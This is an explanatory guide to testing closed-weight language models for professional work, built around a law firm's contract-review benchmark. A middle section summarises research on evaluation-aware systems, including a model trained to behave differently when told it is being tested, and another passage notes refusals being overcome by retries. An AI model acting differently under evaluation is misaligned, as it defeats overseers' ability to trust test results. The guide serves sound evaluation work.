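# Testing closed-weight language models for professional work without access to the weights

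## Why a closed model cannot be checked by reading its code

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text, one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built on such models. Hospitals, law firms, accountants and regulators now use them for professional work. The companies that make the most capable models keep them on their own computers, so a customer sends in a question and receives an answer but never handles the model. Anyone who wants to know whether such a model is fit for a particular job therefore has to give it samples of the job and judge the results.

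Suppose a law firm advises clients who buy companies. Before a purchase, its lawyers read the target company's contracts for change-of-control clauses, which take effect when a company changes owner. These may, for instance, let a lender demand its money back or a large customer cancel. The firm is considering using a hosted language model for the first reading. It collects 300 contracts and asks the model to list every change-of-control clause in each. Its lawyers mark the answers and find 270 right, or 90 per cent.

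### Code and weights

If the firm had bought a conventional clause-finding program, it could also have checked the program by reading its source code, the instructions that programmers write and a computer carries out. The code would contain a rule such as "if a paragraph contains the phrase 'change of control', add it to the list". A reviewer can read that rule and work out how the program will handle contracts it has not yet processed. For example, the program will miss a clause that lets a bank cancel a loan if anyone acquires more than half of the voting shares, because that clause has the same effect without using the phrase. The reviewer can find this fault without running the program and identify the line that causes it. Real programs contain thousands of rules and reviewers overlook things, so programmers also run tests, but reading the code still helps because the program's behaviour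 comes from lines that a person wrote.

A language model also has source code, but surprisingly little. *microgpt*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, trains and runs a very small model in 200 lines of Python code. The program reads a file of about 32,000 first names and starts with 4,192 random numbers, which are the model's weights (also called parameters). At each letter of a name, it uses the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next letter, then adjusts each weight slightly to make the letter that actually follows more probable. After 1,000 names, the typical probability it gives the right letter has risen from about 4 per cent, the same as guessing at random among 27 symbols, to about 9 per cent. It can then produce plausible new names such as "karia" and "lenne".

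Nothing in the 200 lines is specific to first names. If the file is replaced with a list of cities, as Karpathy suggests, the same code will learn to produce invented cities. What the model has learned about names, for example that they often begin with a consonant, is stored in the 4,192 numbers, but not as a rule that someone could look up. The tendency emerges from a long series of multiplications and additions involving many of those numbers.

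Commercial models follow the same scheme on a much larger scale. Their makers train them on trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), then on sample conversations and scored answers, which turns a program that continues documents into one that answers questions. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 3 trillion weights. Reading them would teach a person nothing about contracts, and at one second per weight it would take about 95,000 years.

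### Secrecy and illegibility

The maker withholds the weights from the law firm, and even if it released them, the firm could not read them like code. People often treat these two obstacles as one.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, but a firm that downloaded them would still find no passage that governs change-of-control clauses. It would have to try the model on contracts, just as it would with a closed model. Companies that keep their weights secret cannot simply read their own models either. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies that the company's model Claude learns in training as "inscrutable to us", and reports that following even part of the computation on a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human effort.

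A contract or a law can end the secrecy around a model's weights, but making them legible is a research problem. The weights are still useful to a tester even though nobody can read them. A tester who has them can keep an unchanging copy of the model, record every probability it calculates, and alter the weights to see what happens. This is closer to laboratory work than to code review, and it allows far more than a paying customer can do.

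### What a tester can get access to

The maker of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private, so outsiders can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Anyone can download, run and examine the weights of an open-weight model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly stricter definition of open-weight, under which the maker must also release a full description of the model's design and enough code to run it on any input, but may keep the training data private.

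Customers reach a closed model through a chat window or an API (application programming interface), a paid connection that lets a program send requests to the hosted model. The firm would use the API to avoid pasting in 300 contracts by hand.

Some forms of access fall between an ordinary API and full possession of the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) names them using terms from software testing and adds a category for documents. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the levels in more detail. The table combines the two.

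| Access | What the tester gets | What the tester can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Set tasks and mark the answers; vary the wording; hunt for inputs that make the model fail |
| Partial ("grey-box") | Some internal values, often token probabilities | Measure how strongly the model leaned towards an answer without asking many times over |
| White-box | The weights and all internal calculations | Trace and alter the calculations; use them to search for failures; retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities |
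| Documents ("outside-the-box") | Information on training data, source code, deployment settings and the maker's own tests | Look for test questions in the training data; aim tests at likely weak spots; check the maker's claims |

White-box access includes everything in partial access, and partial access includes everything in black-box access. Documentation is separate from these levels, so a developer can provide extensive documentation about training while giving the tester no more access to the model than any customer has. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside testers often get only an API, and the developer decides whether they get more.

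Papers use these access labels differently. They disagree, for instance, about fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on one's own examples. Casper and colleagues count it as white-box access, Charnock and colleagues count the ordinary kind as grey-box, and *Frontier AI Auditing* groups it with the documents. A reader told that a tester had "grey-box access" therefore still needs to find out what the tester could do.

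Token probabilities matter more to the law firm than the rest of the partial level, because some APIs offer a few of them to ordinary customers. Imagine that the firm asks whether a certain clause is a change-of-control clause, and that the model calculates a probability of 0.55 for "yes" and 0.45 for "no". The system picks one of the two at random in those proportions. The firm sees "yes" and has no idea how close the call was. It could ask a hundred times and count. With the token probability it would know after one request, which is why Charnock and colleagues expect more accurate estimates from this kind of access. (If the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, the final probability is a weaker guide, since the reasoning may have settled the matter by then and might run differently next time.)

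Asking the model how sure it is does not replace seeing its probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues point out that a figure the model writes is not guaranteed to match the probabilities it calculates. They also knew of no closed model since GPT-3 (2020) and Jurassic-1 (2021) whose maker lets users see the probability of any token they choose.

Most outsiders have only black-box access, but it has real merits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for an informative audit because it yields evidence about the particular system being examined, works whatever is inside that system, and makes repeated questioning easy. The maker can change the version, or hidden components around the model, after the test, so the paper goes too far when it describes the results as guaranteed to be faithful to how the system behaves in practice. Official testers also work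 from the outside. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines the applications in one of its evaluation programmes as systems that it has API access to test.

### Why makers keep the weights

Makers have a clear commercial motive for withholding the weights. Training a leading model occupies thousands of specialised chips for months, and a rival with a copy of the weights would have the product without the expense. Michaelov and colleagues link the growing scarcity of information about commercial models to their makers' wish to protect a competitive advantage. Charnock and colleagues note that, even without the weights, an outsider can use token probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design, which is probably one reason makers limit access to them.

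Makers can also cite safety as a reason to keep weights closed. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, sets out the argument in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A company that hosts its model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it permanently loses these options, and anyone with a copy can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. When the institute tested two leading open-weight models on hacking tasks in mid-2026, the safeguards barely hindered the testing. One model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, sometimes refused, but a few repeat attempts overcame the refusals.

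These are decent reasons for not putting weights on the internet, but weaker ones for turning away a tester under contract. Charnock and colleagues describe ways to let testers run deeper measurements through a special API while the weights stay on the maker's servers, with non-disclosure agreements and expiring accounts as safeguards. But they have in mind specialists who look for dangerous capabilities, often before a model's release. A law firm with 300 contracts has much less bargaining power, so it should plan for black-box access and whatever documents the maker chooses to share.

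### Why professionals use closed models anyway

The best closed models are still ahead of the best open ones, though only by months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached each leading open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the open-weight leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows between releases. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and another 29 days had passed since then. Raschka adds that the laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

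Other measures give different gaps. Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the index that Raschka used, also scores new releases on a separate scale. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that Kimi scored 55 on that scale in October, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. However, *Open-weight models*, a running collection of results from the research group Epoch AI, puts the lag in hacking skills at 6 to 7 months in October 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public data and 8 to 10 months on tests with private data. Published questions may have ended up in training data, which would make the smaller figure less trustworthy.

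A general index does not measure work on contracts specifically, so a three-month lead on it might mean a dozen more correct answers for the law firm, or none. The firm can find out only by running the same 300 contracts through an open-weight model as well.

Convenience probably matters as much as quality when customers choose a closed model. A closed model works as soon as the customer has an account, while running a large open-weight one takes expertise and a lot of hardware. At one byte per weight, the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro alone fill three terabytes of memory. Michaelov and colleagues point out that hosting companies will run open-weight models for customers cheaply. The client's documents still go to an outside company in that case.

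There is also a good case for open-weight models, which a firm with confidential files should consider. AISI says the benefits of open weights include private hosting, which sends no data back to the model's maker, and the assurance that no provider can change or retire a model already in use. Open models can also be far cheaper. At list prices, AISI put one long test run at about $85 on either of two closed Claude models and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did less well. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, describes a market balanced between the value of the most intelligent model, which many people still pay for, and the steep drop in cost once an open model can do a given task.

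Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to use an open-weight model whenever they can. This advice is for scientists who want to draw conclusions about language models and why they behave as they do. The law firm instead wants to know how well one service handles its contracts. Michaelov and colleagues accept that a black-box test could in principle answer that question, provided the service stays the same.

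### The firm's test as a benchmark

The 300 contracts and a fixed way of scoring the answers form a benchmark, a set of tasks that the firm can give any model, or the same model again next year. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes benchmarks as a common measuring instrument that is useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but cannot serve every purpose of an evaluation.

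The harness is the software between the benchmark and the model, including prompts, tools, files, time limits and retries. Someone has to decide how to turn scanned contracts into text, whether to send each one whole or in parts, how to word the instruction, and what to do when a request fails. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of government institutes, treats these choices as part of the evaluation's design, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what the model could do. The firm's 270 correct answers are therefore a result of both the model and the harness.

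That leaves 30 wrong answers. The lawyers can read those contracts and may notice that the missed clauses tend to be inside definitions, without their own headings. This gives them a guess about why the language model missed the clauses, but they can't look for a faulty line of code as they would with the conventional program. To check the guess, they need more contracts with clauses hidden in definitions.

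## Deciding what claim the test has to support

A score of 270 out of 300 is good evidence for some claims about the model and no evidence at all for others, so the firm should write down its claim before it settles anything else about the test. "The model is good at contracts" is too vague. The partners might mean any of these:

- The model can find a change-of-control clause that does not use the phrase "change of control".
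- The model does better than an open-weight rival on these 300 contracts.
- The model overlooks a clause in fewer than 5 of every 100 contracts like these.
- The model never overlooks a clause that lets a lender demand its money back.
- The model overlooks clauses in definitions because it gives too little weight to text without a heading.

The further down the list a claim stands, the less the model's answers can do to support it.

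### What each claim needs

If the model lists the voting-shares clause that the conventional program would miss, and a lawyer confirms the finding, that one example shows that the model can find an unusually worded clause. Michaelov and colleagues call this an existence proof and accept it even from a closed model, along with one-off solutions that someone can verify, such as mathematical proofs. Likewise, one overlooked clause proves that the model can overlook clauses. But neither result shows how the model will handle the next contract. The example also has to be hard to get right by luck, unlike a yes-or-no question, which a coin flip answers correctly half the time.

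To show that the model beats a rival, the firm runs both on the same 300 contracts. Even if it cares only about these contracts, it needs an assumption about sampling, because the model's answers vary by chance and one run is only a sample of them. If the model gets 270 right and the rival gets 266, a second run could easily reverse the order. The partners will also be tempted to apply the result to all the firm's contracts, and then the choice of these 300 becomes another source of chance. NIST's draft guidance separates these two sources of variation, according to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University.

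A claim about the failure rate covers contracts that the firm has not yet seen. It requires the 300 to be a random sample of those contracts, or close to one, and the service to stay the same. If a partner picked the 300 from files she remembered as interesting, the result could be far from the rate on next year's work, and picking another thousand the same way would not help. NIST uses the term "generalized accuracy" for accuracy across the wider pool of questions that a benchmark represents. It has published a statistical method for estimating this and tried it on 22 models and three popular benchmarks.

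No number of correct answers can prove that the model never overlooks a lender's clause, though a single failure would disprove it. Even 300 correct answers in a row would not rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100. The firm can either limit its claim to a failure rate or add a protection that does not depend on the model, such as having a lawyer read every loan agreement.

Explaining why the model fails is harder still, although experiments can partly do it. The firm's lawyers could take the contracts in which the model overlooked a clause inside a definition, give each clause its own heading, and run the contracts again. If the model now finds the clauses, the firm knows that the heading changes the answer, but not what inside the service responds to it. The cause might be the model's weights, hidden instructions from the maker, or software that splits long documents, and the answers would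 look the same in each case.

### Two systems that agree on every test

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) argues formally that finite testing cannot rule out hidden differences. The paper is about alignment, meaning whether a system follows the aims people intend for it, but the argument applies to any property that shows only on untested inputs.

Suppose two systems, A and B, respond with the same probabilities to every input in a test but differ on some inputs outside it. The probability of any test transcript is the probability that the tester sends those inputs multiplied by the probability that the system gives those responses. Both are the same for A and B, so the two systems are equally likely to produce any given transcript and any score calculated from the transcripts. No analysis of the results can distinguish A from B better than guessing, and repeating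 the test does not help.

The proof is valid, but its conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption that a pair like A and B exists. As Santos-Grueiro acknowledges, software testers have long known something similar: a program that passes its tests can still fail on a path the tests didn't cover.

Random sampling normally keeps this problem under control. If a model would overlook a clause in 5 per cent of the firm's contracts, its chance of making no such error in 300 randomly chosen ones is about one in five million. So the theorem does not undermine a claim about a failure rate as long as the model behaves the same on test contracts as on real ones. Santos-Grueiro considers systems that don't. He calls a system evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on anything that tends to differ between testing and use. An odd file format could be enough, even if the system does not detect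 that it is in a test.

He illustrates the danger with a simulation in which a program must cross a 10-by-10 grid without touching lava. A bridge on the grid always has visible guardrails during testing, but has them only half the time in use. One program avoids lava whether or not there are guardrails. Another takes the safe route when it detects guardrails and a risky shortcut when it does not. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first program failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the second 0.008 per cent. In use, the first failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the second 48.4 per cent.

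More tests with guardrails would never have distinguished the two programs. But the second program must have failed on nearly every layout without guardrails, so including even a few of those layouts would almost certainly have exposed it. The example shows the need for varied tests as much as the limits of testing.

Santos-Grueiro also built a switch of this kind into a language model. He trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, to give one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced normal use. On new prompts, the model gave the right label every time as long as the instructions kept the exact wording from training. When he reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, it gave the right label in only 15.9 per cent of 2,880 cases and neither label in two-thirds of them. It gave the normal-use label in only one of the 1,440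 cases that called for it.

This is only an existence proof, and Santos-Grueiro presents it as one. He put the switch there deliberately, and it stopped working when the wording changed. The firm can therefore learn very little from the experiment about how likely a commercial model is to handle test contracts differently from real ones.

Another result in the paper is more useful to a tester because it limits how much behaviour can differ between testing and use. Let *V* be the largest possible gap between the two in the probability of any kind of response. Let *I* be the amount of information in the system's input about whether it is being tested or used, measured in nats (a unit like the bit, but based on natural logarithms). If testing and use are equally likely, then *V* ≤ √(2*I*). When the input contains no clue, *I* is zero and behaviour cannot differ. However, the guarantee weakens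 quickly as *I* increases. When *I* is 0.005, less than 1 per cent of its maximum, the gap could still be as large as 10 percentage points.

The firm cannot measure *I*, but it can reduce it by sending test contracts through the same software as live ones, with the same instruction and in the same file formats. It should also use recent contracts, because old dates would distinguish the test from current work.

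### Three problems with closed models

Those limits apply to open-weight models too. Michaelov and colleagues describe three further problems that arise when a researcher uses a closed model.

They call the first the versioning problem. A test result helps predict how a system will behave only if the same name still refers to the same system, and makers often change their products, sometimes without announcing it. On a test of recognising prime numbers, scores moved by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Makers also retire old versions, after which nobody can repeat the test. Even an unchanged model can behave differently on other hardware or when the maker stores its weights less precisely to save memory. In March 2026 the researchers knew of no maker that let users choose an exact version, promised lasting access to it, and gave assurances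 that both could be trusted.

The credit assignment problem is the difficulty of telling which part of a product produced a result. A commercial product may combine the language model with hidden instructions, web search, a calculator, filters, and a memory of the user's earlier conversations. It also has a procedure, which the maker may not disclose, for choosing each word from the model's probabilities. If the product does well at arithmetic, the reason may be the calculator rather than the model. An outsider cannot remove these parts one at a time to find out.

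The third obstacle, the information restriction problem, is that a closed model returns little besides text. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. To test whether a model understands the physical world, a researcher would compare the probabilities it gives to "leaves", which is unusual but possible, and "water", which is not. The model's most probable word may be neither of these, so its answer alone would not show whether it has that understanding. The researcher could ask the model which word makes more sense, but that is a different task. Earlier work suggests that this task gives larger and more heavily fine-tuned models an advantage, so it may overstate the ability of closed models.

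Michaelov and colleagues summarise what this means for different research goals:

| Research goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that something is possible | Yes | Yes |
| Produce a solution that someone can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate what a model does | Only in principle; requires a remedy for versioning | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle; requires remedies for versioning and credit assignment | Yes |
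| Explain a model through its behaviour | Only in principle; requires remedies for all three problems | Yes |
| Explain a model through its internal workings | No | Sometimes; may also require training data or code |

They conclude that closed models are currently generally unsuitable for the last four goals. That is too strict for the firm, which is buying a whole service rather than studying language models. Credit assignment hardly matters to a customer who does not care which part of the service finds the clause, though that customer could not explain why one product does better than another.

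Versioning remains a serious problem for the firm because a trial result becomes weaker evidence with time and with each change to the service, though the firm can repeat the test. Michaelov and colleagues take a stricter view, saying that findings apply reliably only to the particular runs that produced them. Taken literally, this would rule out any purchase based on a trial.

### Whether the score measures what the claim names

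A well-sampled test of a stable product can still mislead if its results are used to claim an ability that the test doesn't establish. NIST gives the example of claiming "mathematical reasoning" based on accuracy at answering maths problems. A model might get the answers right in some other way, such as by recalling similar problems. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

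*Measurement to Meaning* (2025), which borrows its approach from psychological testing, first separates claims about a criterion from claims about a construct. A criterion is something people can observe fairly directly, such as whether the model listed the clauses in a contract. A construct is an abstract quality, such as legal reasoning. Results on the 300 contracts are strong evidence of how well the model lists clauses in similar contracts, but weak evidence of its legal reasoning, because a model could list clauses by recognising typical wording and still give poor advice about them.

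According to Kili Technology, a company that sells data-labelling services, a 2025 systematic review by Bean, Reuel and colleagues of 445 language-model benchmarks found widespread gaps in construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. A high score on a test called "legal reasoning" may therefore be no better a guide to how a model will handle the firm's own work than a high score on a general exam.

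The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives practical steps for construct validity. Evaluators should define what they are measuring, state what they leave out, and explain why the tasks and scoring fit the definition. If an ability has several components, they should measure each one separately or prevent one from distorting the result for another. The firm's test has at least two components, because software must turn a scanned page into text before the model can look for clauses. If a blurred scan loses a paragraph, the model is marked wrong on a clause it never received. That failure fairly counts against the whole service, but to support a claim about the model, the firm would need to run the same contracts again from clean text.

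### What the official guidance covers

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2) on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft is voluntary and is meant for organisations that use AI systems as well as those that build or test them. It covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's July 2026 guide still links to the January draft.

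Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that, under the draft, evaluators should record the ability they want to measure, how they will use the result, and whether a benchmark measures that ability directly or only stands in for it. Automated benchmarks work best for structured tasks with verifiable answers that don't change over time. They work less well when the task is subjective or changing, or when a person works alongside the system. They are therefore better suited to testing whether a model can list clauses than whether the firm's lawyers do better work with its help.

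The Princeton University researchers object that the draft is mostly about capability, which evaluators usually measure as accuracy, and not enough about reliability. They point out that another NIST document defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Accuracy also counts every error equally, whether it is a badly formatted answer or a deleted database. Their comment draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, the newest from late 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the distinction between capability and reliability still holds. They note that 90 per cent accuracy, which is what the law firm's model scored, may be good enough for a system that assists a person but inadequate for one that works alone.

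The International Network's guide covers less than its title suggests. It is for outside evaluators who run existing tests and grade the answers automatically. It does not cover how to build a test, interpret the results, or have experts judge whether a system performs specialised work at a professional level, all of which the law firm needs. The guide also excludes AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with tools, and "uplift" studies, which measure whether people do a task better with AI than without it.

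One warning in the guide still applies to the firm. Evaluators who decide to automate grading tend to drift towards whatever a machine can score easily. A program can check the clause number a model gives more easily than its description of the clause's effect, though the description may matter more to the client.

NIST has since published drafts that address some of the gaps. One, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives, which suits the firm's situation better than choosing among existing benchmarks. NIST is accepting comments on another draft, about uplift studies, until 22 February 2027.

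### The firm's claim in full

The firm wants to know whether it can rely on the model for the first reading. A version that it could test might be:

> The model reviews English-language loan, lease and supply contracts from company purchases, with our standard instruction and document software. It misses a change-of-control clause in fewer than 5 of every 100 contracts that contain one. A lawyer checks every clause the model lists but does not reread the rest of the contract.

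The claim is limited to listing clauses, so the firm doesn't have to show that the model can understand contracts or give advice. It also specifies which contracts it covers. If the firm later takes on a client with contracts in German, or with employment agreements, anyone reading the claim can see that the result does not carry over.

The claim is about overlooked clauses because they are the more harmful error. If the model lists a harmless clause, a lawyer spends a few minutes dismissing it. If it misses a lender's right to demand repayment, the client may buy a company without knowing about the debt. Other users might make the opposite choice. The Network's guide gives the example of an employer screening job applicants, who has to decide whether it is worse to lose a strong candidate or let through a weak one. The law firm could also set a stricter limit for loan agreements than for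 minor supply contracts, but the test would then need enough loan agreements to check that limit.

The claim covers only contracts "that contain one" because a model that returned an empty list for every contract would be right about all the contracts without a change-of-control clause. If half of the 300 had no such clause, the model would score 50 per cent without finding anything.

The description of the human check may be the most important part of the claim. A lawyer who looks only at the clauses on the model's list can catch false entries but not omissions. Having a lawyer review the output therefore doesn't protect against the error the firm fears most. If a lawyer also reads every contract in full, the model is a second reader, and the firm should instead test whether the lawyer and model together miss fewer clauses than the lawyer alone.

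The partners should choose the limit of 5 in 100 before they see any results, based on how many missed clauses they could defend to a client. A firm that already knows the model's score will be tempted to choose a limit that the model just meets. Researchers use the term "preregistration" for committing to their aims and methods before they collect data.

The existing result of 270 right answers on 300 contracts cannot settle the claim, because it does not show how many of the 30 wrong answers were omissions or how many of the contracts contained a clause the model could have missed.

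## Choosing and writing tasks with professionals

The firm wants to know how often the model overlooks a clause, so it needs contracts with roughly the mix of clauses that its lawyers see at work. Several companies and universities have built much larger tests of professional work, and the firm can copy some of their methods and avoid some of their mistakes.

### Listing the work

It is safer to list the parts of the work first and then look for examples of each, because a tester who starts by collecting examples ends up with whatever is interesting or close at hand.

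Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used economic statistics to choose the occupations in *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of office work. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US GDP, then selected the occupations in each sector that earn the most in total and consist mainly of computer work. To measure how much of an occupation is computer work, they used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks occupations down into tasks. They weighted each task by its frequency, importance and relevance, and kept an occupation if at least 60 per cent of its weighted tasks were digital. The benchmark has 30 tasks for each of the resulting 44 occupations, or 1,320 in all. OpenAI has published 220 of them, five per occupation.

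GDPval used task weights to help choose the occupations but not to calculate the score. A weekly task and a yearly project can count the same, so a score of 50 per cent does not mean that a model can do half of anyone's job.

APEX-Agents is a benchmark from Mercor, which recruits professionals to write and grade material for AI developers. It covers only investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Before any tasks were written, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (*APEX-Agents*, 2026) asked 227 people in these jobs how they spend their time. Core work took up 47 per cent of it, and meetings, messages and administration took up much of the rest. The researchers sorted the descriptions of core work into 18 categories and gave the results to the task writers.

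Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, think it is a mistake to choose tasks that mirror the whole economy. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, and expect most AI revenue to come from a few fields where an expensive model pays for itself. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 domains, including chip design, quantitative trading and law, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. This selection is reasonable for tracking the best models, but an insurer would learn almost nothing from the overall score.

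The law firm's own files are a better source than any of these. It can count how many loan, lease and supply contracts its lawyers read last year. It also has to decide which cases to leave out and state those exclusions in its claim. GDPval, for example, excludes work that depends on unwritten knowledge, personal data, specialist software or talking to colleagues, which rules out a good part of many jobs.

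### Collecting cases and writing tasks

Real cases contain awkward details that nobody would think to invent. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark led from the University of California, Berkeley, relies on them. According to Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), a task passes through five stages:

1. An advisory committee finds experts in each field.
2. An expert submits a past project that took days or weeks, with its input files, the software, the expected result and a way to score it.
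3. Reviewers accept the proposal or send it back for changes.
4. Engineers turn it into a task that a computer can run, and try it out.
5. A committee of experts checks the reference answer and whether the scoring is too strict or too lenient.

By June 2026 this had produced 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, although 323 of them were still waiting for the final check.

Professionals often cannot share real files because the files belong to clients, so Mercor staged projects instead. Teams of professionals took roles such as partner and analyst, with one person playing the customer, and spent 5 to 10 days on an imaginary assignment, producing emails, spreadsheets and reports. The 33 resulting "worlds" contain an average of 166 files each. The professionals then wrote 480 tasks that use these files. Staged projects are easier to publish than real ones, but they are probably tidier.

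Whoever writes a task knows where the answer is, so other people have to check it. Each GDPval task went through at least three human reviews and five on average, including one by a specialist who confirmed that a colleague could complete it with the information given. Vidgen and colleagues also gave 96 of their tasks, a fifth of the total, to experts who had neither written nor reviewed them, and had these experts do the work from scratch. This exposed a minor fault in the request, the scoring criteria or the task's description in 10 per cent of cases. Reviewers had already approved those tasks, so solving a task seems to reveal faults that people miss when they only read it.

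Some test makers also try tasks on current models while writing them. Mercor's experts could run a task on three leading models and revise it in response. This keeps a benchmark from being too easy, but it also removes ordinary work that models already do well. It can also favor some models over others. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* notes that OpenAI selected examples for HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, partly because its own models did poorly on them, which makes comparisons with other companies' models less fair. The law firm should never choose a contract for its main sample because a model got it wrong, since the sample would then overstate the failure rate.

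### Questions, deliverables and whole projects

Test makers also have to decide how much of a job to put into one task.

| Format | Example | What it can reveal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam question | MMLU: about 16,000 questions on academic subjects | What a model knows | Low, because a program compares each answer with the key |
| Single deliverable | GDPval: a request, often with a file or two, that takes a professional about seven hours | Whether a professional would prefer the result to a colleague's work | Over an hour of an expert's time per comparison |
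| Long task with many files | APEX-Agents: a request inside a project of about 166 files | Whether a system finds the right files and handles conflicts between them | A team of professionals for 5 to 10 days per project |

Expert grading quickly becomes expensive. To score one model on the public part of GDPval, OpenAI collected three outputs for each of the 220 tasks and had three people compare each output with a professional's work. That makes 1,980 comparisons, or around 2,000 hours of expert time. Agents' Last Exam avoids most of this work by checking results with code. Running a leading model on one of its tasks costs $3 to $10 on average and takes from tens of minutes to several hours.

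Code can check only some kinds of work, however. Sun and colleagues reject a task if the only way to score it is to ask a model whether the result looks right, and they use a model as judge for only a minority of tasks, such as those that produce video. One of their legal tasks, calculating fees from a billing register, has a correct answer, whereas a letter advising a client whether to sue does not. A benchmark that requires checkable answers will therefore contain a larger share of tasks like the fee calculation than lawyers' work does.

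Long tasks can expose failures that a short question would miss. In the September 2026 version of APEX-Agents, the files and emails in each project contain details that the request leaves out, such as the method a bank normally uses for a calculation. Two models, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, searched the emails in only about 15 per cent of runs, although their instructions said that useful information might be there. They did much better in the runs where they searched. GDPval reports a similar weakness in GPT-5, which did worse when the requests were cut to 42 per cent of their original length and left out hints such as where to find the data.

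In the law firm's test, a small version of the single deliverable, the model reads one contract and produces one list. But a later amendment can add or delete a change-of-control clause, so the firm should treat a contract and all its amendments as one case. Otherwise the model could read the original correctly and still give the client the wrong answer.

### Testing for what the client does not ask

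A client may not know enough to ask the right question. A case from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a family of benchmarks that now includes tax work, shows how a test can allow for this.

Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. A US homeowner can usually exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax after living in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. Both of Anna's dates meet that condition. But if the sale were delayed until about the end of August 2027 or later, she would have lived there for less than two of the previous five years and could lose the exclusion.

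An AI agent correctly told Anna that both dates would work but did not mention the deadline. OpenAI's Astra omitted the deadline in all five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus included it in all five. Both models would have received full marks on a multiple-choice question about the two dates.

To write a test like this, a practitioner can start from a past case in which the most valuable advice was something the client had not asked for. The relevant facts belong in the files, not the request, and the advice becomes a separate item in the rubric, the list of criteria for marking the answer. A second practitioner should then work through the case without seeing the rubric. If she doesn't give that advice, it may be unfair to expect it from a model.

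The test also needs matching cases with nothing to raise. For example, a seller who moved out last month has no urgent deadline. Without such cases, a model could do well by attaching every possible warning to every answer, even though a client who receives thirty warnings may overlook the one that matters.

For a purchase due to complete in 45 days, the law firm could include a loan agreement that requires the borrower to request the lender's consent 60 days before a change of owner. The firm asks the model only to list clauses, but a good junior lawyer would point out that the deadline for requesting consent has passed. Since the firm's claim covers only the listing of clauses, the firm should report separately whether the model points this out.

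### Why the scores differ so much

The same model can look excellent on one professional benchmark and nearly useless on another. The latest scores for the five benchmarks come from Patwardhan and colleagues, Mercor's *APEX newsletter*, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Surge AI, and Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. The table also shows how Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored on the four more recent benchmarks. Its GDPx score is from the launch results on SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* site.

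| Benchmark | Top score | Date | Claude Opus 5.5 | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | September 2025 | – | An expert rates the work as good as a professional's, or better |
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | 82.4% (Gemini 4 Argon) | Autumn 2026 | 73.5% | The answer meets every criterion |
| Agents' Last Exam 1.1 | 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) | Autumn 2026 | 43.4% | The result earns full credit |
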